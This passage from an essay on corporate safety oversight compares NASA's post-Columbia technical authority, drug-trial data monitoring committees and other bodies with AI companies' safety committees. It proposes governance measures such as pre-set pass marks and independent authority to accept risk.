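One accident does not prove that the committee failed. The committee may have prevented others, and the panel came off because of poor manufacturing, whereas the crashes came from faulty design and software. The ruling does not prove that the committee did well either, because the question was whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

### NASA's independent engineers

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but the programme's managers did not pursue the request. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had in effect required the engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe.

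Money was part of the problem. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, a presidential commission had recommended an independent safety office. NASA created one at its headquarters, but the shuttle programme went on paying for much of the safety work at the space centres. The shuttle was also flying with more than 3,000 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy it, and NASA had left more than a third of them unreviewed for ten years.

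The investigators' report of August 2003 called for an independent technical authority to set the shuttle's technical standards, decide what counted as an abnormal event and check that each launch was ready. Only this authority would be able to grant waivers. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's costs or schedule.

NASA carried out part of this. It gave the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to specialists for particular systems. Under Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, the agency instead spread the authority among engineering, safety and medical staff, mostly at the space centres. Their funding was still separate from that of the projects they checked, and they could take a disagreement up their own chain of command as far as the administrator. But NASA no longer had the single, separate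 body that the investigators had described.

A serious test came in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the accident. The chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching, because foam might still break off part of the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them, reasoning that the danger was mainly to the shuttle, since the crew could shelter at the space station if they found damage. The two officials accepted his reasoning about the crew and did not appeal. Discovery flew safely in July, though this does not prove that Griffin was right, because risky launches usually succeed. But the officials had put their objection and reasons on record with the final decision-maker before the launch, which Columbia's engineers had not managed to do.

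### Why drug companies follow advice they could reject

In a large drug trial, some patients receive the new drug and others receive a placebo or an existing treatment. To avoid bias, patients and doctors usually do not know who is receiving which, and the company paying for the trial (the sponsor) does not see the results by group until the end. A data monitoring committee, usually a few doctors and at least one statistician with no stake in the result, checks during the trial whether the drug is killing people. A separate statistician sends the committee the figures for each group.

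The committee and the sponsor agree on a charter before they see any results. It says when the committee will meet and what evidence would justify stopping the trial. The rules have to account for repeated checks. Researchers commonly accept a result if chance would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time. But if a committee checks five times and stops as soon as a result passes that test, a useless drug has about a 14% chance of passing at any of the five checks. A widely used rule, named after the statisticians O'Brien and Fleming, therefore requires much stronger evidence at early checks. At the first of five, a result passes only if chance would produce one that strong no more than about once in 200,000 trials. At the last check, the threshold is about 4%, and the overall risk of a false result stays at 5%. Committees often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than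 for benefit.

A clinical trial's monitoring committee usually only advises, and the sponsor decides whether to stop the trial. In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a heart drug on which it had reportedly spent about $800 million, in some 15,000 patients. On 2 December the committee told Pfizer that 82 patients taking the drug had died, against 51 in the comparison group. If the drug made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Pfizer stopped the trial and abandoned the drug the same day, although its executives had been promoting it to investors that week.

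Pfizer had the formal authority to continue the trial, but the committee had the information. An AI company's board is in the opposite position, because it has the right to decide but depends on executives for the facts. A sponsor that wants to argue with its committee has to look at the results by group, which can ruin the trial's value as evidence. The sponsor has also accepted the stopping rule before knowing whether the rule would help or hurt its drug. If it continues after hearing that patients are dying, it has to answer to regulators and hospital ethics committees, doctors may stop enrolling patients, and the families of those who die later can sue.

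A monitoring committee can also report concerns outside the company. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring committee told the company and the government bodies supporting the trial that the figure might rest on outdated data. One of those bodies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, made the concern public within a day. Two days later AstraZeneca issued a corrected figure of 76%. The correction was small, but the company could not have kept the disagreement private.

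### How AI companies compare

| | Can the internal body measure harm in time? | Are there agreed standards? | Who stands behind it? | What does delay cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Losses, yes; rare disasters, poorly | Capital rules, but no common rulebook for measuring risk | Bank examiners | Profits that rivals may take |
| Boeing | Defects, if staff record them | Certification rules | The Federal Aviation Administration | Late deliveries |
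| NASA | Poorly, with few flights | NASA's own, with many waivers | No outside regulator for shuttle safety | Missed launch dates |
| Drug trials | Yes, by counting deaths and injuries in each group | Statistical rules and a charter | Drug regulators and ethics committees | Lost sales, and a wait for patients if the drug works |
| AI companies | Some misuse, yes; the worst harms, only through tests | Mostly the company's own | Attorneys general and some new laws | Idle chips and lost ground to rivals |

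Internal restraint works best in drug trials, but of these four fields, drug trials are the least like AI companies. An AI company's safety committee has no control group for a catastrophe that has never happened, so it has to judge danger from tests whose meaning people dispute. Its position is closer to that of NASA's engineers in 2003, who had a worrying sign, little data and managers who wanted to keep to a schedule.

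An AI company cannot withhold safety results from its developers, who need them to fix the model, but it can still follow the order of events in a clinical trial. The directors could approve the pass mark before testing begins, so that management could not choose it after seeing the results. The testers could then send the results to the directors and management at the same time.

The rule about repeated checks applies to safety tests of models almost unchanged. A model so unsafe that it has only a 10% chance of passing a test has a 41% chance of passing within five attempts if the company's small adjustments between attempts make no real difference. A committee that sees only the passing result will think the model is safe. It should know how many attempts there were, and the company should have to meet a stricter standard after each failure unless it can show what it fixed.

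NASA's experience supports giving the power to grant safety exceptions to someone who isn't responsible for meeting deadlines. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate can accept the risk that remains after safeguards, and is also responsible for the release. If the company gave the power to accept that risk to a technical officer with an earmarked budget and no responsibility for releases, the chief executive would have to ask for an exception instead of granting one. As NASA's 2006 launch shows, the officer would also need the right to appeal to the board, or the chief executive could overrule the objection.

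All of these comparisons are limited because an AI company may lose more from a delay. When Pfizer stopped its trial, other companies testing similar drugs faced much the same rules, and the deaths gave them a reason to be careful too. An AI company that stops may lose customers to a competitor with weaker rules and no similar committee. Its directors will therefore need stronger evidence of danger before they stop, but the evidence they have is usually weaker than a count of deaths.

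AI companies' safety committees also have less outside support. After the panel blew off in 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 aircraft and stopped Boeing from increasing 737 MAX production, regardless of what Boeing's directors thought. Attorneys general can enforce the SSC's power to halt a release, but they do not examine each model as a drug regulator examines each drug. An AI company could partly make up for this by promising in writing that if management rejects its safety committee's advice, the committee may send its reasons directly to the attorney general. The chief executive could still disagree with the committee but could not keep the disagreement inside the company.
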